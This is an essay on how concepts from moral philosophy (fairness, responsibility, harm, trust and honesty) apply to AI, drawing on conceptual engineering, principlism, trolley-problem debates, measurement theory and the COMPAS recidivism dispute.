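# Fairness, responsibility and harm: how concepts from moral philosophy apply to AI

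## Moral concepts and what it means to apply one to an AI system

Fairness, responsibility and harm are normative concepts, which people use to say how things ought to be or to judge how things are. Moral philosophers developed them by thinking about people and the institutions they run, such as courts, firms and states. Regulators, engineers and journalists now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence. They call a hiring program unfair, ask who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes, and say that a chatbot harmed someone. We need to examine both AI and the concepts themselves to decide whether the concepts keep their meaning in these uses and whether they correctly describe anything there.

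Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan without any employee reviewing her application. A computer program estimated from her income, debts and payment history that she had an 18 per cent chance of defaulting, and the bank rejects everyone above 15 per cent. If she says the refusal was unfair, she is complaining about how the bank treated her, either compared with other applicants or compared with what it owed her regardless of how it treated them. If she asks who is responsible, she wants to know whether the bank, the firm that sold it the program or the people who built the program must answer for the refusal, and whether any of them deserves blame. If she says the refusal harmed her, she is claiming that it left her worse off, which depends on what would have happened otherwise.

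Whether a decision was unfair, whether it did harm and whether anyone is to blame are separate questions, and they can have different answers. Suppose a bank's program refuses a shop owner a loan because it counted her postcode against her for no good reason, and the next day another bank lends her the money at a lower rate. The refusal was unfair, but on a common account of harm it did not harm her. If the bank had instead held every applicant to the same sensible rule, and she lost her shop because she couldn't get the money, the refusal would have harmed her but may not have been unfair. She might also lose the shop because of an error in her file that nobody could have known about, and then no one would be to blame.

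### The parts of an AI decision

The bank's program contains a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer works through the training data, here the records of past borrowers and whether they repaid, and adjusts these numbers until the function's output fits the records well. Given a new applicant's details, the model produces a prediction, an estimate of something the bank does not yet know, in the form of a score, here 18 per cent. To turn a score into a decision, the bank needs a threshold, the value at which a score leads to one treatment rather than another. Its managers chose 15 per cent. The decision system consists of the model, the threshold, the staff who may overrule the result, and the procedure for appeals.

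People often call "the algorithm" unfair without saying which part they mean, and different people control different parts. The applicant might object to the training data if the bank refused people like her for years and so has few records of how they repay. She might object to the threshold, which is a business choice about how much risk to accept.

Much of the current argument concerns a different kind of model, the general-purpose language model, which is trained on a huge body of text and produces text in reply to whatever a user writes. The same model may draft a letter, explain a diagnosis or write a program. When a developer connects such a model to software that lets it send messages, run code or spend money, engineers call the resulting system an agent. In moral philosophy, however, an agent is a being that acts, typically for reasons. An engineer who calls a system an agent is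 describing what it can do through other software. This leaves open whether the system is an agent in the philosophical sense.

### Concepts, conceptions and disputes that last

The applicant and the bank's manager may both want the bank to be fair and still disagree about what that takes. The manager thinks it is enough to hold everyone to one threshold, while the applicant thinks it also matters how often the model is wrong about people like her. Philosophers would say that they share the concept of fairness but hold different conceptions of it, where a conception is a worked-out view of what the concept requires. The distinction is familiar from John Rawls, who presented "justice as fairness" as one conception of justice among others.

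Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) argue in *Design for values and conceptual engineering* that two ways of making a word precise are conceptions of the same thing if they serve the same function. Rawls was looking for principles for assigning rights and duties, so a rival who wants such principles is still talking about justice, while someone who proposes to call a thing just if and only if it is hot has changed the topic. The choice of conception also affects what engineers build. A team that sets out to build a democratic social media platform will work on secure voting tools if it thinks voting is central to democracy, and on channels for information and protest if it thinks contestation is. The functional test still leaves room for disagreement, since people also disagree about what a given concept is for.

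Some of these disagreements may never end, and for good reasons. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that the proper use of certain concepts inevitably involves endless dispute about what their proper use is. He illustrated this with an imaginary sport that has no points and no referees. Teams bowl at something like skittles, each in its own style, with one emphasizing speed and another direction. Supporters all agree that "the champions" are the team that plays best, but they disagree about which team that is, and nobody can produce a rule for weighing speed against direction.

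On Gallie's account, people use an essentially contested concept to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and it may change with circumstances in ways nobody can specify in advance. Each party also knows that others contest its use of the concept and has some grasp of their criteria. A merely muddled word could meet these conditions, so Gallie added two more. The parties must look back to an exemplar whose authority they all accept, and their competition must plausibly sustain or improve what the exemplar achieved.

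Social justice was one of Gallie's examples of an essentially contested concept. He found two conceptions of it in popular use: people should get what they merit, and people should cooperate so that everyone who takes part has the necessities of a worthwhile life. People appeal to both in arguments about lending. If fairness is also essentially contested, further research will not give an engineer the correct definition to build into a model, though she can still find good arguments for one conception in a particular setting. Gallie's idea does not cover every moral concept, however. It applies to concepts that credit someone with a valued achievement, and a harm is not an achievement. He also thought that the central concepts of ethics appear, in everyday use, to have a single agreed description, and he left them for separate discussion. Anyone who holds that harm or responsibility is essentially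 contested therefore needs a further argument.

### What a concept presupposes

Concepts have presuppositions, conditions that a case must meet before the concept can sensibly apply to it. People who argue over conceptions of a concept assume that the case meets these conditions, but sometimes it doesn't. Blame presupposes an agent with some control over what happened and some knowledge of it, which is why nobody blames a landslide. Harm presupposes someone whose life can go better or worse, so damaging a bicycle does not harm the bicycle.

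The AI system's role therefore matters. In the loan case, the model is a means by which the applicant was harmed, and the concept of harm applies in the ordinary way because the applicant has a life that can go badly. Saying that the bank harmed the model by deleting it presupposes that the model also has a life that can go badly, which is in doubt.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, reviews experiments in which participants attributed wrongness, blame and even culpable states of mind to AI systems. In one experiment, participants blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to a fairly similar degree. Such results are evidence about how people use the word "blame", but they cannot settle whether the robot meets the conditions for it. Philosophers disagree on that question, as *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sets out. Some hold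 that an artificial system with a sufficiently complex organisation could have the capacities that moral agency requires, such as rationality and normative judgment. Others hold that current systems fall short because they lack consciousness or moral understanding, or cannot act for reasons.

Trying to apply a moral concept to AI can have one of three results. The concept may fit unchanged, as harm does in the applicant's case. It may not fit, as blame doesn't fit the model if the sceptics are right. Or it may fit only after someone revises it, usually by replacing one conception of it with another.

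Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven use autonomous weapons, which act without direct human operation, as an example of revising the concept of control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow assumed that responsibility requires control, and that controlling a system requires being able to causally influence what it does. Nobody seems to have that influence over an autonomous weapon, so nobody could be responsible for what it hits. Johannes Himmelreich proposed instead that a commander has control if, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she withheld it. On that conception, she may well be responsible for what the same weapon hits. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven hold that which conception to prefer depends on what purpose the concept should serve. Philosophers call judging and revising concepts by their purpose "conceptual engineering".

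New technology often creates pressure to revise moral concepts. In *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, Hopster and colleagues (2023) call this pressure conceptual disruption and distinguish gaps, overlaps and misalignments.

A conceptual gap exists when people lack a concept for describing or evaluating something new. Social robots, machines that interact with people in humanlike ways, may have created one. Moral philosophy takes reflective human beings as the model for moral agents, and sentient animals as a model for moral patients, beings to whom others owe consideration. If a robot deserves some moral standing, neither model is enough to determine what kind.

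In a conceptual overlap, more than one existing concept or conception seems to apply and people are unsure which to use. In *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, Hopster and Löhr (2023) give the example of whether a robot companion could love its owner. A good enough robot would meet a conception of love based on speech and behaviour, but the robots of the time did not meet one that depends on emotions and intentions. Hopster and Löhr expect the makers of such robots to favour the behavioural conception.

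In a conceptual misalignment, a concept seems to apply smoothly, but using it works against the values of the people who use it. Hopster and Löhr give the example of a public dispute in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and spoke of "digital minds" that no one could reliably control. Critics at the DAIR Institute, a group of AI ethicists, replied that such wording attributes agency to language models, when accountability belongs to the people who build them. Readers who accept the wording may blame the models instead of those people.

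The borders between these categories are not sharp, and Hopster and colleagues grant that one person's gap may be another's overlap. Misalignment is also harder to establish than a gap or an overlap, because people use the word without hesitation and notice the problem only on reflection. The charge against the open letter also depends on the factual premise that language models lack the capacities of a responsible agent. If they had those capacities, it would be accurate to call them agents, and this objection would fail.

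### Trust and reliance

Trust, for example, differs from reliance. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts from the observation that people can keep relying where they no longer trust. After a poisoning scare, a shopper may still buy food at the local shop because she counts on the new security guard to frighten poisoners off. But she has lost her reliance on other people's good will towards her, which is roughly what Baier took trust to be. Trust and mere reliance also differ when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

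Many philosophers hold that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, breaks trust into components. A person who trusts someone to do something has confidence in him, believes him competent and is vulnerable to what he does. On most accounts, she also expects him to act from a certain motive, either good will towards her or a commitment to what he ought to do, and may feel betrayed if he fails. A passenger can be confident in a self-driving car, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. But the car feels nothing for her and cannot bear responsibility, so Ryan concludes that she can rely on it but cannot trust it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues similarly that, unlike a human clinician, a medical AI system has no good will towards a patient and no motive to act in her interests.

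On one account of trust, motives are irrelevant and to trust is simply to predict well from past performance. Ryan accepts that AI satisfies this account but regards it as a description of reliance. His example is a sexist employer who treats his female staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct, but it would be odd to say that they trust him.

Ryan was arguing against a European Commission expert group, which in 2019 had asked for trustworthiness from the technology itself as well as from the people and organisations behind it. He worried that talk of trustworthy technology diverts responsibility from developers and users, which makes his objection a charge of misalignment. He confined the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. He described machines as giving pre-defined responses, which fits a language model poorly because nobody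 writes its replies in advance. The argument does not need that description, however, because its main premise is that nothing matters to the system, and a wider range of abilities would not by itself show that something does.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend a thinner conception, on which being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations and does not require good will. On their view, machines have a modest kind of obligation because they have functions. A heart ought to pump blood, and a car's GPS ought to map an accurate route when it is working normally in normal conditions.

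Kelp and Simion borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley to discuss betrayal. A colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he has no duty to, so if he doesn't, he disappoints his colleagues without betraying them. Perhaps betrayal is the failure to meet an expectation based on a norm. AI systems are subject to norms that come from their functions, and in that sense they could betray. Kelp and Simion also appeal to ordinary speech, in which people talk of trusting their cars, and to a practical need for trust. AI diagnoses certain cancers much better than doctors do, and patients who do not trust it may be unwilling to rely on it.

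Ordinary usage gives them some support. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) describes research by Malle and Ullman in which everyday uses of trust words fell into two groups, performance trust (reliable, capable) and moral trust (sincere, ethical). People tend to care about performance when dealing with machines.

Kelp and Simion's answer about betrayal is less convincing. A failing heart violates the norm of its function, but its owner has nobody to resent, which suggests that betrayal takes more than a broken norm. Thin trustworthiness is also always relative to a particular task. J. Adam Carter objected that YouTube's recommender system might fulfil its function of keeping people watching, and so count as trustworthy, while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, and that this is the right result. Perhaps it is, but then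 the bank's model may be perfectly trustworthy at protecting the bank's money, and the applicant would still not know how it will treat her. The thin conception is good enough for deciding whether to use a system for a stated purpose, but it gives no reason to treat the system, rather than the people behind it, as the party that let someone down.

The choice also matters for other concepts that presuppose trust, such as honesty. The AI company Anthropic, for instance, names honesty as a core part of the character it wants its language model Claude to have. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue that someone who acts honestly gives others reasons to trust her to cooperate with them, and that this takes more than avoiding falsehoods. In their example, Mary's new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully answers that her ex has been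 ill for a fortnight, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. Since honesty of this kind presupposes trust and not mere reliance, they conclude that it applies only to systems that are appropriate to treat as persons. Anyone who accepts both this conclusion and Ryan's argument can call a language model accurate or inaccurate, but not honest.

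## Methods for carrying a moral concept into a new field

Ryan disagreed with Kelp and Simion about trust in AI partly because he started from the components of trust and they started from the functions of machines. Anyone who brings a moral concept into a new field has to choose whether to start from general principles, familiar cases, their own considered judgments, the purpose of the concept, or a definition precise enough to allow measurement. People used all of these methods long before AI, but each runs into a different problem when applied to AI.

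### Principles borrowed from medicine

American bioethics took its modern form after a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. In the aftermath, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), which sets out four principles: respect for autonomy (let people make their own decisions), non-maleficence (do not harm them), beneficence (do them good) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). Philosophers call this approach principlism. It appeals partly because people who disagree about moral theory can still use it. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes the four as "mid-level principles", meant to bypass theoretical disputes that nobody can settle.

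Principles this general give very little guidance until someone works out how to apply them. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) distinguishes specification, which adds content to a general principle, from balancing, which settles how much each principle weighs when they conflict. *Compassionate Principlism* recounts Beauchamp and Childress's example of a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her to stay late. She considers whether the library can wait and whether a colleague could step in. If the patient will probably die without her, the patient's need outweighs her promise.

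Suppose a company runs a counselling chatbot, and a user writes that she is thinking of ending her life and wants nobody to know. The principle of autonomy favours keeping her confidence, and the principle of beneficence favours alerting someone. The company might specify both principles in a rule that conversations stay private unless a user describes a plan to kill herself soon. But suppose a user describes only part of a plan, and her only emergency contact is a husband she says is violent. The rule doesn't cover this case, so someone has to balance the two principles. *Principlism's Balancing Act* objects that neither specifying nor balancing can work without a theory of what is good and bad for people, which principlism does not supply.

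Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, applied the four principles of bioethics to AI. They sorted the 47 principles in six prominent statements of AI ethics under these headings, placing privacy, for example, under non-maleficence. They needed a fifth heading, explicability, because the workings of AI are often invisible or unintelligible to everyone but experts. Explicability combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) argues that explicability is not really new, since it reduces to older principles such as justice and respect for autonomy.

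Other reviewers also found agreement, but on a slightly different set of principles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, who read 84 documents and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. Beneficence and autonomy are missing from that list. The degree of convergence a reviewer finds therefore depends somewhat on how she groups the principles. Floridi and Cowls warned that similar terms in the documents often meant different things. They could not always tell, for example, whether non-maleficence meant that developers should do no harm or that the technology should do none.

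Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. Developers mostly work for companies that owe duties to shareholders, and their work has no equivalent of the patient. When a bank buys a credit model, the developer's client is the bank, not the loan applicant. Doctors have also long debated what a good doctor does, and the profession rewrote its codes after its worst failures. AI developers come from many backgrounds and may never learn how their choices affected people.

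The other two differences Mittelstadt identified between medicine and AI concern institutions. Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and precedents that turn principles into daily practice, whereas methods for building values into software had mostly stayed in universities. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, but software engineers in most countries don't need one, so they can keep working even if a professional body expels them. Mittelstadt cited a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on engineers' everyday decisions. He also cited a meta-analysis in which codes changed conduct only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

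One reply is that the four principles never depended on anything specific to medicine. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* points out that Beauchamp and Childress drew them from "common morality", the norms they think apply to everyone everywhere. *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* makes the same reply and gives an AI case for each principle, illustrating autonomy with recommender systems, for example, and justice with the misuse of risk scores in criminal justice. This is a good defence of the principles' content, but Mittelstadt mostly questioned whether anyone would act on them, and people can ignore even valid principles.

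A better reply is that governments can supply some of the missing conditions, and have begun to do so since 2019. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy have all reached legislation, which weakens the point about sanctions. But the principles are still hard to translate into practice. According to the same work, the documents never converged on how to measure any of them. Two lenders can both sign a declaration supporting fairness, for example, and build models that treat the same applicant in opposite ways. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reports that software practitioners generally know the principles but struggle to apply them, and that principles can conflict with no indication of which takes precedence.

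### Cases and analogies

People can also start from a particular case they feel sure about. They look for the feature that explains their verdict, then check whether the new case shares it and whether any other difference between the cases matters. If the comparison holds, they apply the same verdict to the new case.

The best-known attempt to carry a moral concept into AI uses the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think she may. In a variant, she can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, and most people think she may not, though the numbers are the same. The problem is to explain the difference. When self-driving cars appeared, several writers noticed that a car might also have to choose between hitting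 one person and hitting five. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, traces the comparison back further, to a 1996 book in which Frances Kamm imagined a driverless ambulance whose programmers must decide whether it may run over pedestrians to get dying patients to hospital.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, used a website to put dilemmas about self-driving cars to the public. In each session, a visitor saw 13 accidents that the car could not avoid. Each accident had two possible outcomes, depending on whether the car swerved, and the visitor clicked on the one she preferred. The scenes varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers, fit or less fit people, and high or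 low social status. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely visitors were to spare characters with an attribute than characters without it, averaging over everything else in the scene. For age the difference was 0.49. Because visitors always had to spare one side, this means they spared the young in about three choices out of four. The other strong preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer, and there were weaker preferences for women over men and for people of higher status. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed a preference. Preferences differed more between countries. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents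 fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern, and the preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster.

Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers need to know what the public will accept, because safer cars save nobody if people refuse to use them. They did not say that cars should follow these results. Even for that purpose, the data have limits. Visitors chose to come to the site and are not a representative sample of any country. Nyholm also reports that the same research group found that people want other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own car to protect the person inside. A survey that asks people to judge from outside the car may therefore be a poor guide to what they will buy.

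The philosopher John Harris, whose criticism Nyholm summarises, objected to the survey because he thought a society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. Other critics doubt the analogy between trolley cases and self-driving cars. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, found three differences between programming a car and standing at the switch. First, the bystander decides alone and in an instant, while engineers, regulators, lawyers and customers settle a car's behaviour together and in advance. Second, trolley cases set aside legal and moral responsibility, which companies that sell cars cannot do. Third, the bystander knows exactly who will die on each track, while a car's software has only probabilities, such as a 60 per cent chance that the shape ahead is a person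 and some chance that swerving will kill nobody.

Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that trolley cases suggest a design in which the car follows a moral rule written by its designer. A system that learns to drive from data may have no place to put such a rule. He thought the more important ethical questions arise on ordinary journeys. A car approaching a crosswalk with a poor view has to trade a little of its passengers' time against a small risk to anyone about to step out. Cars with the same software make that trade in the same way many thousands of times a day, so a slightly wrong setting could kill more people than true dilemmas would.

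Real crashes give this some support. Nyholm describes one from 2016 in which a driver died because his Tesla, in autopilot mode, did not distinguish a white truck from the bright sky. The car made a perceptual error rather than a choice between victims. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* goes further, arguing from vehicle dynamics that a real car will never face the imagined dilemma because its best response is always to make an emergency stop. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* answers that every car will behave somehow in an unavoidable crash, whether its makers planned that behaviour or not. Both claims can be true, because always braking as hard as possible is itself a crash policy, one that ignores how many people are ahead and how old they are. Whether that policy is acceptable is still a moral question, though a much smaller one than the headlines implied.

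Nyholm concludes that the comparison is bound to help, since listing the ways it fails shows what matters in real crashes. That is true of almost any bad analogy, so it is a low standard. Invented cases are probably more useful for testing a concept than for setting policy. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) use them to test the concept of a "stakeholder". Under one influential design method, a stakeholder is anyone who uses a system or is affected by it, and designers should take every stakeholder's values into account. Ajmani and colleagues show that this definition gives the owner of a for-profit prison a claim to be included. The case shows that the definition is too broad, even if no prison owner ever attends a design meeting.

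### Reflective equilibrium

One of the Moral Machine's strongest results is that most visitors to the site would save a child over an older person. This conflicts with a 2017 rule from a German government commission on automated driving, which said that cars facing an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Because the principle conflicts with most visitors' judgment about the case, neither can settle the question alone.

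Reflective equilibrium is a method for resolving conflicts among considered judgments about cases, candidate principles, and background theories, which include facts as well as wider moral views. The reasoner adjusts each in light of the others until they fit together, and nothing is exempt from revision. Nelson Goodman described the method for logic, and John Rawls named it and applied it to justice.

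A committee writing rules for a car maker might start with two judgments, that a car should spare a child before a pensioner and that it should not spare an executive before a homeless man. Someone proposes that a car should save as many years of life as possible. This explains the judgment about the child, but homeless people die younger on average, so it also favours the executive, and the committee drops it. Someone else proposes the German rule, which fits the judgment about the executive but not the one about the child.

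The committee asks why it wanted to save the child and finds two reasons: a child has more life ahead of her, and she cannot be expected to judge traffic. The second reason supports driving slowly wherever children may be present, which does not require ranking lives in a crash. If that reason explains most of its original judgment about the child and the pensioner, the committee can give up that judgment, keep the German rule against letting age decide who dies, and add a rule about speed near schools. It also checks whether cameras often mistake short adults for children, which would be a further reason to keep the German rule.

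Another committee could start from the same place and reach a different conclusion. It might find that the years a child stands to lose matter most to it, keep its judgment, and write an exception into the rule. Both views would be coherent, and the method does not determine which is correct. The committees must also decide how widely to look. *The independence of medical ethics* distinguishes seeking equilibrium within one domain from seeking principles that cover all of morality. The committee that banned the use of age can stop here if it is considering only driving. If it is considering all of morality, it must also reconcile the ban with its view of whether hospitals may favour the young when ventilators run short.

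The method is hard to start using on AI because it needs judgments that people hold with some confidence. People have many such judgments about children and traffic, but few about whether a company wrongs anyone when it deletes one of a thousand running copies of a chatbot. Judgments that are recent and likely to change soon are a weak test of a principle.

### Redesigning a concept

When the concept itself is the problem, conceptual engineers propose to change it, either because it is defective or because it worked well until conditions changed. Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022), in *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, give marriage as an example of a defective concept. A concept of marriage that excludes same-sex couples is clear, but it may lead people to regard those couples' relationships as inferior. Hopster and Löhr call the second kind of change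 adaptation, and their example is brain death. By the 1960s, mechanical ventilators could keep patients breathing who had no significant brain activity. Doctors did not know whether to call these patients alive or dead, and so whether switching off the ventilator would kill them or whether surgeons were allowed to remove their organs. The new concept of brain death, with its own rules of conduct, gave doctors and families clear guidance again.

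Veluwenkamp and colleagues see their work on technology as improving concepts, while Hopster and Löhr think such work mostly adapts them. The choice affects how to judge the result. Someone adapting the concept of control to self-driving cars will ask whether it still does what it did for ordinary cars, but someone who thinks the old concept always let manufacturers off too lightly will also want the new one to correct this.

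van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, extracts a procedure from such projects and illustrates it with control. The engineer asks what the current conception is. Here it is the one Sparrow assumed, control as causal influence. Then he asks what the concept is for, which in this setting is to reduce the risks people impose on others and to help assign responsibility fittingly. Next he asks where it falls short. A passenger with an emergency button can influence what the car does, but she may have half a second to react, and it seems wrong to say that she was in control. Finally he proposes a conception that would do the job better. One candidate is "meaningful human control", which requires that the car respond to a person's reasons and that its design let others trace its behaviour back to her. Van de Poel suggests that a trial should follow, since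 a definition can fail in use like anything else.

Van de Poel argues that the procedure works only for specific concepts, such as meaningful human control, which have a definite function in a definite setting. Generic concepts, such as control, freedom or responsibility, serve many functions in many settings, so anyone redesigning one has no single function to test the new version against. They also cannot change it in isolation, because people reason from it to many other concepts. A new concept of control, for example, would also alter what people say about democracy and autonomy. They have little power over how millions of people use a common word. Any proposal will also be controversial, because people's disagreements about a concept like liberty are partly political, and a philosopher's definition would only hide them.

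Van de Poel reads the history of brain death as support. The Harvard committee that proposed the concept in 1968 answered narrow questions about how to treat comatose patients and when surgeons could take organs, without trying to say what death is. Doctors soon adopted its answers. People were less enthusiastic when they took the committee to be redefining death in general.

Fairness and harm seem generic by this test, since people use both words in families, courts, sport and medicine. If van de Poel is right, philosophers should not redesign the concept of fairness but design something narrower, such as a standard for credit scoring. However, people often trust a narrow concept because it shares a name with a broad one. A bank that advertises a "fair" score and defines the term in a technical appendix benefits because its customers understand the word in its ordinary sense. It is hard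 to keep the two meanings separate when the name was chosen for their similarity.

Changing a concept that everyone uses raises the question of who has the authority to do so. Professional bodies have some authority over their own terms, as astronomers do over "planet". Van de Poel doubts that anyone has it for generic concepts, because philosophers have no mandate and a government that redesigned liberty for its citizens would be authoritarian. He allows that people can change such concepts indirectly, through argument and political action, but he does not regard this as conceptual engineering. In AI, some people exercise this power without settling who has the authority to do so. A company that trains a language model to refuse harmful requests has to give its staff some account of what counts as harmful, and it applies that account to every user.

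### From concept to score

Engineers often need to express a moral concept as a number, but the concept itself doesn't specify how to measure it. Social scientists have long had the same problem with intelligence, democracy and poverty, which can't be observed directly. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied social scientists' methods to AI and argued that many harms from AI systems come from a mismatch between what people meant to measure and what they measured. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Wallach and colleagues set out steps for measuring such concepts, adapted from the work of the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier.

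The background concept of creditworthiness is everything people loosely mean by the word: having enough money to repay, being someone who keeps promises, having repaid past debts. The systematised concept is an explicit definition chosen from those meanings, such as the probability that an applicant will repay in full. The indicator is the procedure used as a proxy for it, perhaps a model trained to predict which borrowers will fall more than 90 days behind. The score is the procedure's output for one applicant, such as an 18 per cent chance of default.

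Mistakes can enter at every step, and those in the early steps are the easiest to miss. Suppose a bank has lent to 100 teachers and 100 fruit pickers, and 90 in each group eventually repaid in full. The bank records a default whenever a borrower falls more than 90 days behind, even if the borrower later catches up. Pickers earn most of their money in one season, so 20 of the 90 who repaid had fallen that far behind, compared with 5 of the teachers. Adding the 10 in each group who never repaid in full, the bank's records show 30 defaults among the pickers and 15 among the teachers. A model that uses only occupation and learns these rates perfectly will give pickers a 30 per cent risk and teachers 15 per cent. If the bank rejects everyone above 15 per cent, it will accept the teachers and refuse the pickers.

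Whether this is an error depends on what creditworthiness means. If it means repaying in full, the two groups are equally creditworthy and the indicator is wrong about the pickers, but if it means paying on time, the indicator is right. More data would not help, because the model already predicts its target perfectly.

Jacobs and Wallach describe tests that can expose such problems. The simplest is for reliability. If nothing about an applicant changes, her score next week should be much the same. Validity, or whether the score measures what it is supposed to, takes several tests. A score has face validity if it looks plausible to people who know the subject. It has content validity if the indicator covers the whole of the systematised concept and nothing irrelevant. Testing content validity also involves checking whether people dispute the concept itself. The bank can check convergent validity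 by comparing its scores with those of another accepted measure, and discriminant validity by checking that its scores do not simply track something else, such as the applicant's age. It can check predictive validity by seeing whether the scores predict related outcomes, such as missed rent. It can check hypothesis validity by seeing whether the scores support things it already has good reason to believe, such as that losing a job makes repayment less likely.

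Their last test, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the score. If the bank refuses pickers for ten years, it will have no recent records of pickers who repaid, and other lenders may take the missing history as a bad sign. Some measurement theorists think such effects are irrelevant to a measure's accuracy. But a credit score partly shapes the lives it describes, so a bank that ignores these effects may later mistake them for evidence that the score was right.

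General-purpose language models make the early steps harder. A lender knows what a repaid loan looks like, but someone who wants to know whether a model is "biased", or good at "reasoning", faces a background concept with many meanings and a model that people use for thousands of purposes. Wallach and colleagues object that evaluators often go straight from the loose concept to test questions without writing down what the questions should measure. Two tests with the same name may then rank the same models differently, and nobody can say which ranking is mistaken. Wallach and colleagues add that people with no technical training can dispute a definition once it is written down. A fruit pickers' union, for example, could argue about whether a late payment should count as a default, although it could not audit the bank's model.

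## Fairness as a statistical property

Engineers can try to measure fairness by choosing a number to stand for it. For most of the measures proposed, they compare a system's predictions with what people went on to do, and check whether some rate is the same in different groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, this research took off after a dispute in 2016 about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict crime.

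### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, bases the estimate on answers to 137 questions, which come from defendants or their criminal records. The questions cover whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but none is about race. Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low risk (1 to 4), medium risk (5 to 7) or high risk (8 to 10).

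These scores can affect how long someone spends in prison. *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 article by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecutor had agreed to recommend a year in county jail. The judge saw Zilly's scores, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal the judge cut this to 18 months, the sentence he thought he would probably have given without COMPAS.

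The article's main charge was that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The reporters had obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the people scored at that stage and looked up what happened to them. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a prediction of it, as ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. The table gives their counts, where "flagged" means a medium or high score.

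| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, reoffended | 1,369 (true positives) | 532 (false negatives) | 1,901 |
| Black, did not reoffend | 805 (false positives) | 990 (true negatives) | 1,795 |
| White, reoffended | 505 (true positives) | 461 (false negatives) | 966 |
| White, did not reoffend | 349 (false positives) | 1,139 (true negatives) | 1,488 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had missed 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants. Criminal records explain only part of the difference. Using the same data, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7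 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge.

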